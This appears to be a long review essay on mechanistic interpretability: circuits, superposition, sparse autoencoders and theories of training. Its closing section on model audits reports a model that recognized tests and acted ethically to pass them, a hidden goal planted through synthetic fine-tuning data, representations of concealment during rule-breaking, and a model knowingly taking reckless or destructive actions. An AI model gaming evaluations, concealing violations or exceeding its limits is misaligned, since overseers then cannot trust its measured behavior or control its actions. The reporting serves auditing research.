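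Different tasks can also share components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits GPT-2 medium uses for the indirect-object task and for a task that lists three colored objects and asks for the color of one. About 78 percent of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same. The main difference was that the heads that steer the model away from the wrong name contributed little to the color task, which the model got right only 49.6 percent of the time. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the second circuit work like the first, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. They had to direct the heads toward the wrong colors themselves, so the experiment shows that later parts of the circuit can use the signal, but not that the model can produce it.

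More recent studies have also found computations that recur. In 2025, researchers tracing addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku found that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts that never mention a sum, such as a citation in which the year can be calculated from the journal's volume number. Llama's addition neurons also serve calendar questions. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) describes a pattern that recurs several times within one task. When a model reads a story, it attaches matching reference codes to related pieces of information at different positions. A later attention step matches the codes and retrieves the information it needs. The model uses one such *lookback* to work out which object's state a character knows about, and another to fetch the word for that state.

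### Testing for chance and for a single function

A transformer's wiring is a poor basis for counting motifs, because any three heads in different layers can form a feed-forward loop through the residual stream, while feedback within a single pass is impossible. In Itzkovitz and Alon's model, too, the feed-forward loop is the only closed pattern of three nodes when all the arrows point one way. A useful null model would have to preserve the order of the layers and compare the strengths of connections rather than whether they exist.

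Zambra, Maritan and Testolin tried something close to this with small multilayer perceptrons in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Motifs emerged during training, but which ones depended strongly on how the researchers chose the starting weights. As with Artzy-Randrup's growing networks, the process that builds a network can leave patterns in it whether or not they are useful.

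Claims of component reuse also need a null model. GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads, so two random sets of 25 would share fewer than two on average. The 78 percent overlap is far higher, but random sets are too weak a baseline because some heads affect almost everything the model does and would appear in both circuits even if the tasks had nothing else in common. The equivalent of Milo's randomization would draw sets of heads that are just as important across ordinary text and measure how much those sets overlap. Merullo's intervention is better evidence that the heads do the same thing in both tasks than any amount of overlap.

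The best case for a component with one function is an attention head in GPT-2 small that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied in *Copy Suppression*. If earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", it makes a second "love" less likely. The researchers tested this description on ordinary text instead of a single task, and it accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect. The description also explains why the head lowers the score of the correct name in the indirect-object circuit. The name already occurs in the sentence, so the head suppresses it as it would any other repetition.

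Other heads are less consistent. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "three" into "four" in models from several families, ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. But one such head in a Pythia model also helped complete acronyms and copy earlier words. A researcher who found its counterpart in another model could expect it to give the next item in a sequence, but couldn't assume that this was its main function.

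For copy suppression to become a middle-range theory, someone would have to state which models should contain copy-suppression heads and then identify candidates from the weights of a model nobody has studied. They could predict which words each candidate will suppress before running any text through the model, then compare the results with those for equally influential heads in the same layers. If many candidates turned out to do something else, copy suppression would be, like the bi-fan, a recognizable arrangement of parts with no characteristic behavior.

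## Linear directions and superposition: principles said to hold for all networks

Copy suppression and normalization cover limited classes of heads and neurons, but two other ideas from circuit research are much broader. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, it stores more features than it has neurons by letting those directions overlap. Many researchers came to treat both as facts about neural networks in general and designed some of their main tools around them. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire had helped find the original evidence for superposition. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence.

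### Features as directions

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes two parts of the hypothesis from a 2024 note by Chris Olah. Under *composition as addition*, a network represents two features together by adding their vectors. Under *intensity as scaling*, a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $c_i$, the activation vector is

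$$a \approx \sum_i c_i v_i$$

Plenty of evidence supports some version of the idea that networks represent concepts as linear directions. In 2013, researchers found that taking a model's vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". Linear probes, which each read a single direction, can recover the latitude and longitude of cities. Researchers can also steer a model toward negative reviews, for example, by adding one vector to its activations. The architecture gives some reason to expect linear directions, because layers add vectors to the residual stream and can easily pick out a direction in it by multiplying by their weights.

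But linear probes and steering vectors can only find linear structure. Their success shows that networks represent a lot of information linearly, but reveals little about whatever these methods miss.

Some features don't fit the simple version of the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles. A position on a circle takes two numbers, and March isn't a stronger version of January. This exception is mild because, as Hewitt notes, linear methods can still read the circle. We only have to allow a feature to occupy a plane instead of a line. Csordás and colleagues found a more serious exception in small recurrent networks they trained to repeat sequences. These networks stored positions in layers, like an onion, using the size of a vector where the hypothesis predicts a direction.

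Hewitt looked for counterexamples in ordinary language models and found two kinds. In the first, a single steering vector made a model do four different tasks depending on the vector's length, which contradicts the principle that scaling a vector changes only the intensity of what it represents. In the second, two vectors each steered the model toward one task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task, which contradicts the principle that adding vectors combines what they represent.

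These experiments are a good reason not to assume that a model will respond linearly to an intervention. They are weaker evidence about what models do without intervention, because Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors with these odd properties. Hewitt replies that vectors from more common methods, such as averaging activations, are no more natural. If so, those vectors are also weak evidence about ordinary processing.

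The strong version of the hypothesis is that *all* features in every network are linear, and the onion networks appear to be counterexamples. The weak version, that some features are linear, is almost certainly true but can't be used to predict which features of a new model will be linear. Researchers mostly use the hypothesis as a working assumption, and it has been productive.

### Deriving the month circle from text

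A more specific claim has better support. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) use the training text to derive why models represent the months in a circle. They first show that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. For example, March and April occur together about as often as August and September.

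To see why this produces a circle, suppose that neighboring months have an association of 1 and all other pairs have 0. Number the months $j$ from 1 to 12 and give each one the value of a wave that repeats $k$ times a year. Adding the values of a month's two neighbors gives

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(j-1)}{12} + \cos\frac{2\pi k(j+1)}{12} = 2\cos\frac{2\pi k}{12}\,\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12}$$

The result is the same wave multiplied by a factor that measures how much of the association table it accounts for. The factor is 2 for $k=0$, 1.73 for $k=1$, 1 for $k=2$ and 0 for $k=3$. A word embedding model gives each word one vector and fits the vectors' inner products to the associations as closely as possible. If the vectors have few dimensions, the model keeps the waves with the largest factors. The wave with $k=0$ has the same value for every month, so the first wave that distinguishes months is $k=1$.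 Its cosine and sine put the months on a circle. The same mathematics makes Fourier waves the natural patterns for modular addition, but here the symmetry comes from how people write.

Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word embedding models and found that large language models match the predictions. Historical years, which don't wrap around as months do, form a smooth curve. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, the geometry of the months remained. They explain this with a hidden variable that affects many words at once. For months it might be the season, since "snow" occurs more often with January than with July.

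*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. If the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words stay the same under a group of transformations, the words' embeddings consist of entries from the group's irreducible representations. Irreducible representations also appeared in networks trained to combine permutations. For words for objects in the night sky, this produces a spherical arrangement that other researchers had recently found in language models.

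This account does well on the four tests. Researchers can use word counts from a corpus to predict a shape in a model nobody has examined, and the prediction should fail where the symmetry doesn't hold. The sphere was already known, though, so new families of words would be a better test. The account also doesn't explain how a model uses the shape. For example, Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a circle but adds them in base 10.

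### Storing two features in one dimension

People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The paper *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity can occur without superposition. A network with two neurons and two features can store the features along directions that don't line up with either neuron, so that both neurons respond to both features. This isn't superposition, which requires more features than dimensions.

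*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a very small network. It receives $n$ features, compresses them into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $I_i$ is its importance, and training minimizes the average of $L$. Each column of $W$ is the direction that the network uses to represent one feature.

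A network with one dimension can represent two equally important features by giving them opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. It then reads the first feature from positive values of $h$ and the second from negative ones. If only the first is active, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and the network recovers both values exactly. If the second is also active, at 0.5, then $h = 0.3$ and the network returns 0.3 for the first and 0 for the second. The network can instead store only the first feature and always output the average value for the second.

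Suppose that each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and that an active feature is equally likely to have any strength between 0 and 1. Then the average error is $p^2/3$ if the features share the dimension and $p/3 - p^2/4$ if one of them has it to itself:

| How often each feature is active | Error with both features stored | Error with one feature stored |
|---|---|---|
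| 90 percent | 0.270 | 0.098 |
| 50 percent | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 10 percent | 0.003 | 0.031 |

Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below 4/7. It causes errors only when both features are active at once, which rarely happens if each is rare. The toy model therefore predicts that networks will use superposition for *sparse* features, those absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained networks with five features and two dimensions. With dense features, the networks stored two at right angles and ignored the rest. With sparser features, the networks stored four in opposite pairs, and with even sparser ones, all five in a pentagon.

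High-dimensional spaces have much more room for this. If we pick two directions at random in $m$ dimensions, the square of their overlap averages $1/m$. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, that is about 0.0002, so a network could store far more than 4,096 features with little interference, as long as few are active together.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used superposition to explain why larger language models predict text better. When a toy model represents only the most frequent features, its loss depends on how often the others occur. When it represents all features with overlaps, which is called strong superposition, its loss is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for a wide range of feature frequencies, because doubling the dimensions halves the interference and the loss it causes. They report that four families of open models have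 strong superposition and match this prediction, and that the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow, also agrees with it.

This is the best evidence that superposition matters in real language models, because it leads to a number that could have come out differently. But it concerns the width of the model's vectors and provides little evidence about whether individual neurons have one function or several.

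### The tool built on superposition

If features overlap, looking at one neuron at a time won't separate them. Sparse autoencoders are meant to do that. For each activation vector $a$, training adjusts the dictionary's directions $d_i$ and their non-negative strengths $f_i$ to minimize

$$\Big\|a - \sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate descriptions, and the second penalizes descriptions that use many directions or large strengths. Researchers hope that the simplest accurate description will consist of the features the network itself uses. But this assumes that both principles hold. A sparse autoencoder will describe any network's activations as a sum of a few directions, even if the network doesn't work that way.

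The results have been mixed. Sparse dictionaries produced many interpretable features, and related methods let researchers trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that passing a model's activations through one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time made it predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. When a large dictionary is trained twice on the same network, many of the features also differ between runs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, then described a wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

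Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they used the neurons to trace circuits directly. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the main directions of variation in the activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did.

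### Cammarata's second look

The most famous evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, where one neuron responded to both cats and cars. In another example, a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, a car feature in one layer seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next, apparently stored there for a later layer to retrieve. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron uses the combination, so the car feature is never retrieved. The cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by *MIT Technology Review*.

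Cammarata also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had the strangest neurons, but they did not.

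This is a fair test because one experiment changed only the architecture and the other changed only the size. It shows that the mixed responses in InceptionV1's last layer weren't an unavoidable result of having too few neurons. The original researchers described their neurons correctly, since the cat and car neuron did respond to cats and cars, but if Cammarata is right, they were wrong about the reason.

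The evidence for language models is more preliminary. A neuron's activation in a modern model can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats the two signs, or *poles*, separately. In audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The new percentages depend on which weak activations researchers ignore and what they count as one job. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and advises against relying on the exact figures.

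Many neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains most of these cases by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that the network had packed unrelated things together at random.

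### What the critics and the follow-up studies add

Critics mostly objected to how much the essay claimed. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but thought it did not significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

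In November Goodfire published measurements for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of MLP neurons, called experts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons. A second model used these to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage and was right 95 percent of the time, though the task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, replacing a neuron with a simulation based on its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing it. Most neurons had a single function or one clearly dominant function, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some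 are truly polysemantic.

An independent group, inneratom-ai (2026), tested the sparsity result on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Goodfire tested also looked less sparse when the group included an always-on expert that Goodfire had left alone, and it then needed 12 percent of its active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted tokens among experts.

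None of this contradicts the estimate of 90 percent, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately, because a neuron can be active often and still have only one function. But the counts help explain why Hilton and Cammarata view the same models so differently. Someone could label every neuron correctly and still not know how 286,000 of them together produce the next word.

Whether a neuron has a single function also depends on whether we judge it by its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent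 or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the sequel, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Both sides may be partly right, because neurons and the residual stream are different places to store information. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap in both places would create too much noise and partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a vector of 4,096 numbers, in which at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another. Unless the neurons mostly write combinations of a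 few thousand independent features, some of what they write has to overlap.

This would reconcile Cammarata's clean neurons with the scaling result of Liu and colleagues, which depends on the width of that vector. It would also mean that the toy model is a better guide to storage than to computation. Researchers have had trouble finding clear cases of computation in superposition. One toy network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to an accidental mixing of inputs in the training setup. The advantage disappeared without the mixing.

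The toy model is a good theory of its own setup. It predicts when features will share dimensions, given their sparsity and importance, and explains why. For a real network, nobody has an independent list of features or knows how sparse they are. Sparse autoencoders can supply a list, but they assume much of what the list would be used to test. Superposition in the residual stream is therefore a plausible hypothesis with one good quantitative success, while the claim of superposition in neurons looks increasingly like an overgeneralization.

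### A principle from one circuit

Cammarata writes that the car circuit was the only example of its kind that the team showed or that Cammarata ever saw. One circuit is enough to suggest a hypothesis, but the hypothesis then influenced what people studied. Olah, in a note for Anthropic, recalled once considering superposition the most important problem in the field. Anyone who believed that neurons were too tangled to understand had little reason to examine thousands of them, so fewer people were likely to find the evidence that they weren't.

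Recursive generalization could turn out the same way. Its evidence covers many more neurons than the car circuit's did, but it depends mostly on one company's researchers judging which meanings are related, usually after seeing the neuron. With enough intermediate steps, almost any two things can seem related. Clean neurons might also differ between models, since nearly all the neurons in Gurnee's five versions of GPT-2 lacked a close counterpart in the other versions.

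A better test would use snapshots from training. Researchers could examine a neuron partway through training, predict which new inputs it will come to respond to, and check the predictions against its responses when training ends. Checking predictions made for other neurons against those same responses would show how often such guesses succeed by luck.

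## Circuit research and a mathematical theory of training

Tracking how neurons change during training is a step from describing a network toward explaining it. Some theorists want to go much further and derive what networks learn from the mathematics of training. Many circuit researchers instead hope to find general principles by studying the insides of trained networks, while skeptics suspect that no compact theory exists.

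### What learning mechanics would predict

Simon and colleagues expect the general theory to be a kind of mechanics. Gradients move a network through the space of possible weights during training, just as forces move objects through physical space. Learning mechanics would use the architecture, data, task and update rule to predict how training unfolds, which representations form, what the final weights are like and how well the network performs. These predictions would mostly concern overall statistics, much as the physics of gases deals with pressure and temperature rather than individual molecules.

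Their best argument is that parts of the theory already work. Normally, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so developers can't find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Theorists calculated how the settings should change with width so that even an extremely wide network keeps learning features. In transformers set up this way, the best learning rate stays nearly constant across widths, so developers can tune it on a small model, using less compute. But the calculation assumes widths approaching infinity and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

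Other parts are still missing. A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but nobody can reliably predict from first principles how fast it will fall. Simon and colleagues regard this prediction as a decisive test for any theory of scaling.

Learning mechanics could give circuit researchers better definitions. They have no agreed mathematical definition of a feature, but they usually assume that features are directions, that each is located in an identifiable part of the network, that only a few matter for any one input, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. Simon and colleagues want to work out from the data and the training process when these assumptions hold. The theory could also explain why mechanisms form, as the Fourier derivations do for modular addition.

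In return, circuit researchers give theorists phenomena to explain, such as induction heads. They also connect the mathematics to what the parts of a network represent. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats in terms of pixels, so we can't work out from a theory of weights and gradients alone that a neuron detects dogs.

### Explaining a network by its history

The biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics can play a similar role for trained networks. They credit the comparison to Naomi Saphra, whose essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) criticized researchers for studying only finished models. She gives the example of a bird feeding a cuckoo chick, which Europeans thought for centuries was being a good host. People can tell that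 the bird is being tricked only by considering how cuckoos evolved.

A structure in a trained network may likewise be a leftover from early training or a side effect. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra cites neurons that respond to a single class of image. Classifiers performed better when researchers kept these neurons from forming. Ablation at the end of training doesn't always show whether a neuron serves its supposed function, because removing one that interacts strongly with the rest of the network can do damage for unrelated reasons. Training history provides further evidence, since a structure and the ability it supports should appear together.

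Saphra's own work shows that a model's final snapshot can be too little to explain how it generalizes. Text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into clusters that generalized differently, which suggested that training had trapped them in separate regions of the loss landscape. But the models in one cluster might just have been moving more slowly toward the other. Earlier snapshots showed that models near the center of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

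A history of how a network trained is not yet a theory of training. Frank (2025) points out in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* that Dobzhansky's line leaves out how natural selection designs biological circuits by trial and error. Similarly, knowing that induction heads form after previous-token heads wouldn't explain why they form in that order. Researchers do know the exact update rule used in training, so they can try to derive the order from it, as Muşat and colleagues did for a simplified network.

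### Measuring the geometry of the loss

Developmental interpretability studies the stages of training through the geometry of the loss. It builds on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Its central quantity is the *local learning coefficient*, $\lambda$, which measures roughly how many directions in weight space the data pin down. Around a solution, the volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks approximately as

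$$\text{volume} \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

Here is how a single weight contributes to $\lambda$, if the loss rises as shown when the weight moves by $u$:

| Rise in loss | Range of $u$ with a rise below 0.01 | Range with a rise below 0.0001 | Contribution to $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2$ | 0.20 wide | 0.02 wide | 1/2 |
| $u^4$ | 0.63 wide | 0.20 wide | 1/4 |
| None | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 |

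Two weights can also share a constraint. If the loss rises as $(u+v)^2$, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so together they contribute only 1/2.

The coefficient $\lambda$ measures a solution's complexity. As *Patterning* (2026) explains, Bayesian learning favors the simpler of two solutions with equal loss. With $n$ training examples, it gives each solution a weight roughly proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, so with 1,000 examples, lowering $\lambda$ by 1 makes a solution about 1,000 times as probable. The best argument for the approach is that this could explain why training produces one algorithm instead of another. But developers train networks by gradient descent, which may not favor the same solutions. The exact coefficient is also generally hard to determine and requires separate mathematical analysis for each kind of model, according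 to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026).

Researchers can still estimate it and watch for changes. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages that earlier researchers had found in a language model's training. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. It then began to form previous-token heads, and later induction heads. The researchers couldn't determine the main changes in the fifth stage, so it's possible to detect a stage before knowing what the model is learning in it.

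Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether the geometry agrees with a circuit found by intervention. They studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets and assigned roles to 26 of its 144 attention heads and MLPs. When they removed the directions that track open brackets from the components that write those directions, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Removing random directions made little difference.

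At 154 points in training, the researchers measured how steeply the loss rises when each component's weights move slightly, and how much ablating the component changes the predictions. Changes in the two measures had a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they compared each component's steepness with the typical ablation effect across the whole model. Most of the agreement reflects a trend that the components share, so it wouldn't help identify which of them belong to the circuit.

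An estimate of the learning coefficient did better at the end of training, when its ranking of the components correlated at 0.64 with their ranking by ablation. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, for which the researchers hadn't identified a circuit. They also estimated how many directions the data constrain in each component. Changes in this count correlated with changes in ablation effects at 0.47 for components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grow stronger along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't change the count. For now, these geometric measures are more useful for following the model's overall development than for locating a new mechanism.

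### Whether people can understand what networks learn

Even a complete record of training would be of limited use to circuit researchers if people could not understand the resulting algorithms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize.

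Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can handle new inputs only to the extent that it has captured regularities in the world, which its training data inherit. Anything regular can be described more briefly than by listing every case. Explanations are also compressed descriptions, so a network that generalizes should contain something to explain. But a short description isn't always understandable. Reading a compressed computer file, for example, doesn't help anyone understand the original. Getting from a short description to an understandable one requires a separate assumption, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field's project is intractable without it.

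The small networks that do modular addition and InceptionV1's curve circuit both fit the conjecture well. Language models are a harder test. Lindsey and colleagues got no satisfying insight from most of their prompts, though their method could be the reason. Cammarata reports that most neurons have one main function, but someone could know those functions without understanding an algorithm that uses thousands of neurons. Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions that AI models both wrote and used. Their results are good evidence that short descriptions exist, but weaker evidence that people can understand how the network works.

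The conjecture is also hard to refute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks memorize answers or use bags of faulty heuristics, so a defender could dismiss any baffling part of a network as not a real algorithm. They also hold that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts, purposes, and need for precision. Someone testing the conjecture would have to fix all of these in advance. For example, researchers could choose behaviors at random, give people a one-page explanation of each, and ask them to predict the effects of new ablations. A control group should get explanations of randomized networks, because those explanations can also look plausible, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns.

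Some of the field's leading teams, including Anthropic's (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), no longer make full understanding their main goal. They changed course largely to work on more urgent safety problems, so the change is little evidence against the conjecture.

### Doubts about the units

Circuits may also be the wrong things to look for. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from a Darwinian picture in which gradient descent selects among circuits as nature selects among organisms. But its predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and as its environment, and the obvious answers don't seem consistent. The essay concludes that defining circuits is the main problem rather than a detail to settle later. The circuit tests support this, since the number of connections in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit depends on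 how much of the behavior it has to reproduce.

One reply is that a science can make progress with vague units. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, decades before biologists knew what genes were made of. But geneticists could already predict the proportion of each type of offspring from a cross, whereas circuit researchers can rarely predict anything comparable about a new network.

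A better reply is to let training define the units. CarolusRenniusVitellius tentatively suggests looking for things that gradient descent selects together, and the derivations for small networks already do something similar. In He's equations for modular addition, the natural unit is a single frequency in a single neuron, and in Muşat's network it is the three numbers that form the induction head. In both cases, training set the boundaries rather than a threshold. However, the units in He's equations are separate only while the weights are tiny, and nobody has derived such units for a full language model.

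Other skeptics accept that networks contain circuits but doubt that the circuits have much in common. The essay *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* argues that gradient descent may never start building a general algorithm that would help only across many situations. Gradient descent calculates how to change each weight to do better on each training example, then averages the changes, and no single example favors the first steps toward such an algorithm. But evolution tests random changes over whole lifetimes, so it can favor general abilities that help an organism each time it uses them. If this is right, comparing training to evolution makes networks look more general than they are.

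The many rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama fit this view. But gradient descent can also produce general solutions. Networks that grok modular addition learn one, and Llama reuses its decimal adder for calendar questions. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that are faithful to the model, and cites the work on sparse weights. The circuits in that work come from models trained to have few connections, so they show that simple circuits are possible but not that ordinary models have them.

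Even if language models are mostly special cases, a theory of training could still be compact. Natural selection takes a few sentences to state, yet it has produced millions of species. The special-cases view is therefore a bigger problem for people who hope circuits will add up to a theory than for those who expect a theory from the mathematics of training.

### Where the comparison with physics and biology misleads

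Comparing circuit research to biology and the theory of training to physics is most useful for showing how the two can divide the work. Circuit researchers don't have to derive a circuit from gradient descent before explaining what it does, just as biologists didn't have to derive the heart from particle physics before explaining how it pumps blood. Simon and colleagues add psychology as a third level, which covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

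Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to both physics and evolution. Physics applies to every eye, but it takes evolutionary history to explain why human eyes have a blind spot and octopus eyes don't. Similarly, a theory of overall statistics could succeed in the way physics does and still leave most circuits unexplained. To explain a particular circuit, it would also need to describe the structure of the training data, as Karkada's derivation of the month circle does. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems.

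The comparison can also make learning mechanics sound more settled than it is. Molecular biologists could rely on mature theories in physics and chemistry, but circuit researchers don't have such a foundation yet. Unlike the laws of physics, a theory that treats today's architectures and optimizers as fixed could go out of date.

Unlike evolutionary biologists, who can't rerun the history of life, AI researchers can train the same network again with different data or another random seed. In this respect, their task is easier than the comparison suggests. Saphra uses differences between such runs to check whether a structure and a behavior are actually associated. But outsiders rarely get snapshots from even one training run of the largest models.

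## Whether auditing each model can replace a general theory in AI safety

Developers release new models every few months and can't wait for a mathematical theory of training. Instead, they can examine each model for dangerous properties before release (a *model audit*) and judge it by what they find. If audits work well enough, AI safety may not need general claims about neural networks.

### Looking inside one model

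Auditors can learn a lot by giving a model tasks and reading its answers, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently from usual. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how this happened in 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. It had become much better at recognizing tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

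Researchers at Anthropic responded by steering the model. A researcher can get a steering vector by taking the difference between a model's activations on two prompts that differ in the relevant respect. The Anthropic team derived one for test recognition from a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

The true rate could be higher than that figure, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because changing the activations can have side effects, and these may have caused some of the misbehavior. Smith and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

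Nobody knew the right answer for Sonnet 4.5, so the audit couldn't show how reliable the method was. In an *auditing game*, the organizers know the answer because they plant the problem themselves. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to uncover it. One way to plant a goal is to fine-tune the model on synthetic documents, which are texts made up for the purpose. Smith and colleagues regard the game as a direct test of whether researchers can understand what happens inside a model. They also list uncovering a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders, which otherwise disappointed them.

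### Internal methods in the 2026 model reports

Anthropic now examines the internals of commercial models as part of its published assessments. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use the model in agentic tools. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the assessment, researchers regularly found internal representations of rule violation and concealment when the model broke rules, even if its written reasoning gave no sign of either. They found no coherent misaligned goals.

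In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

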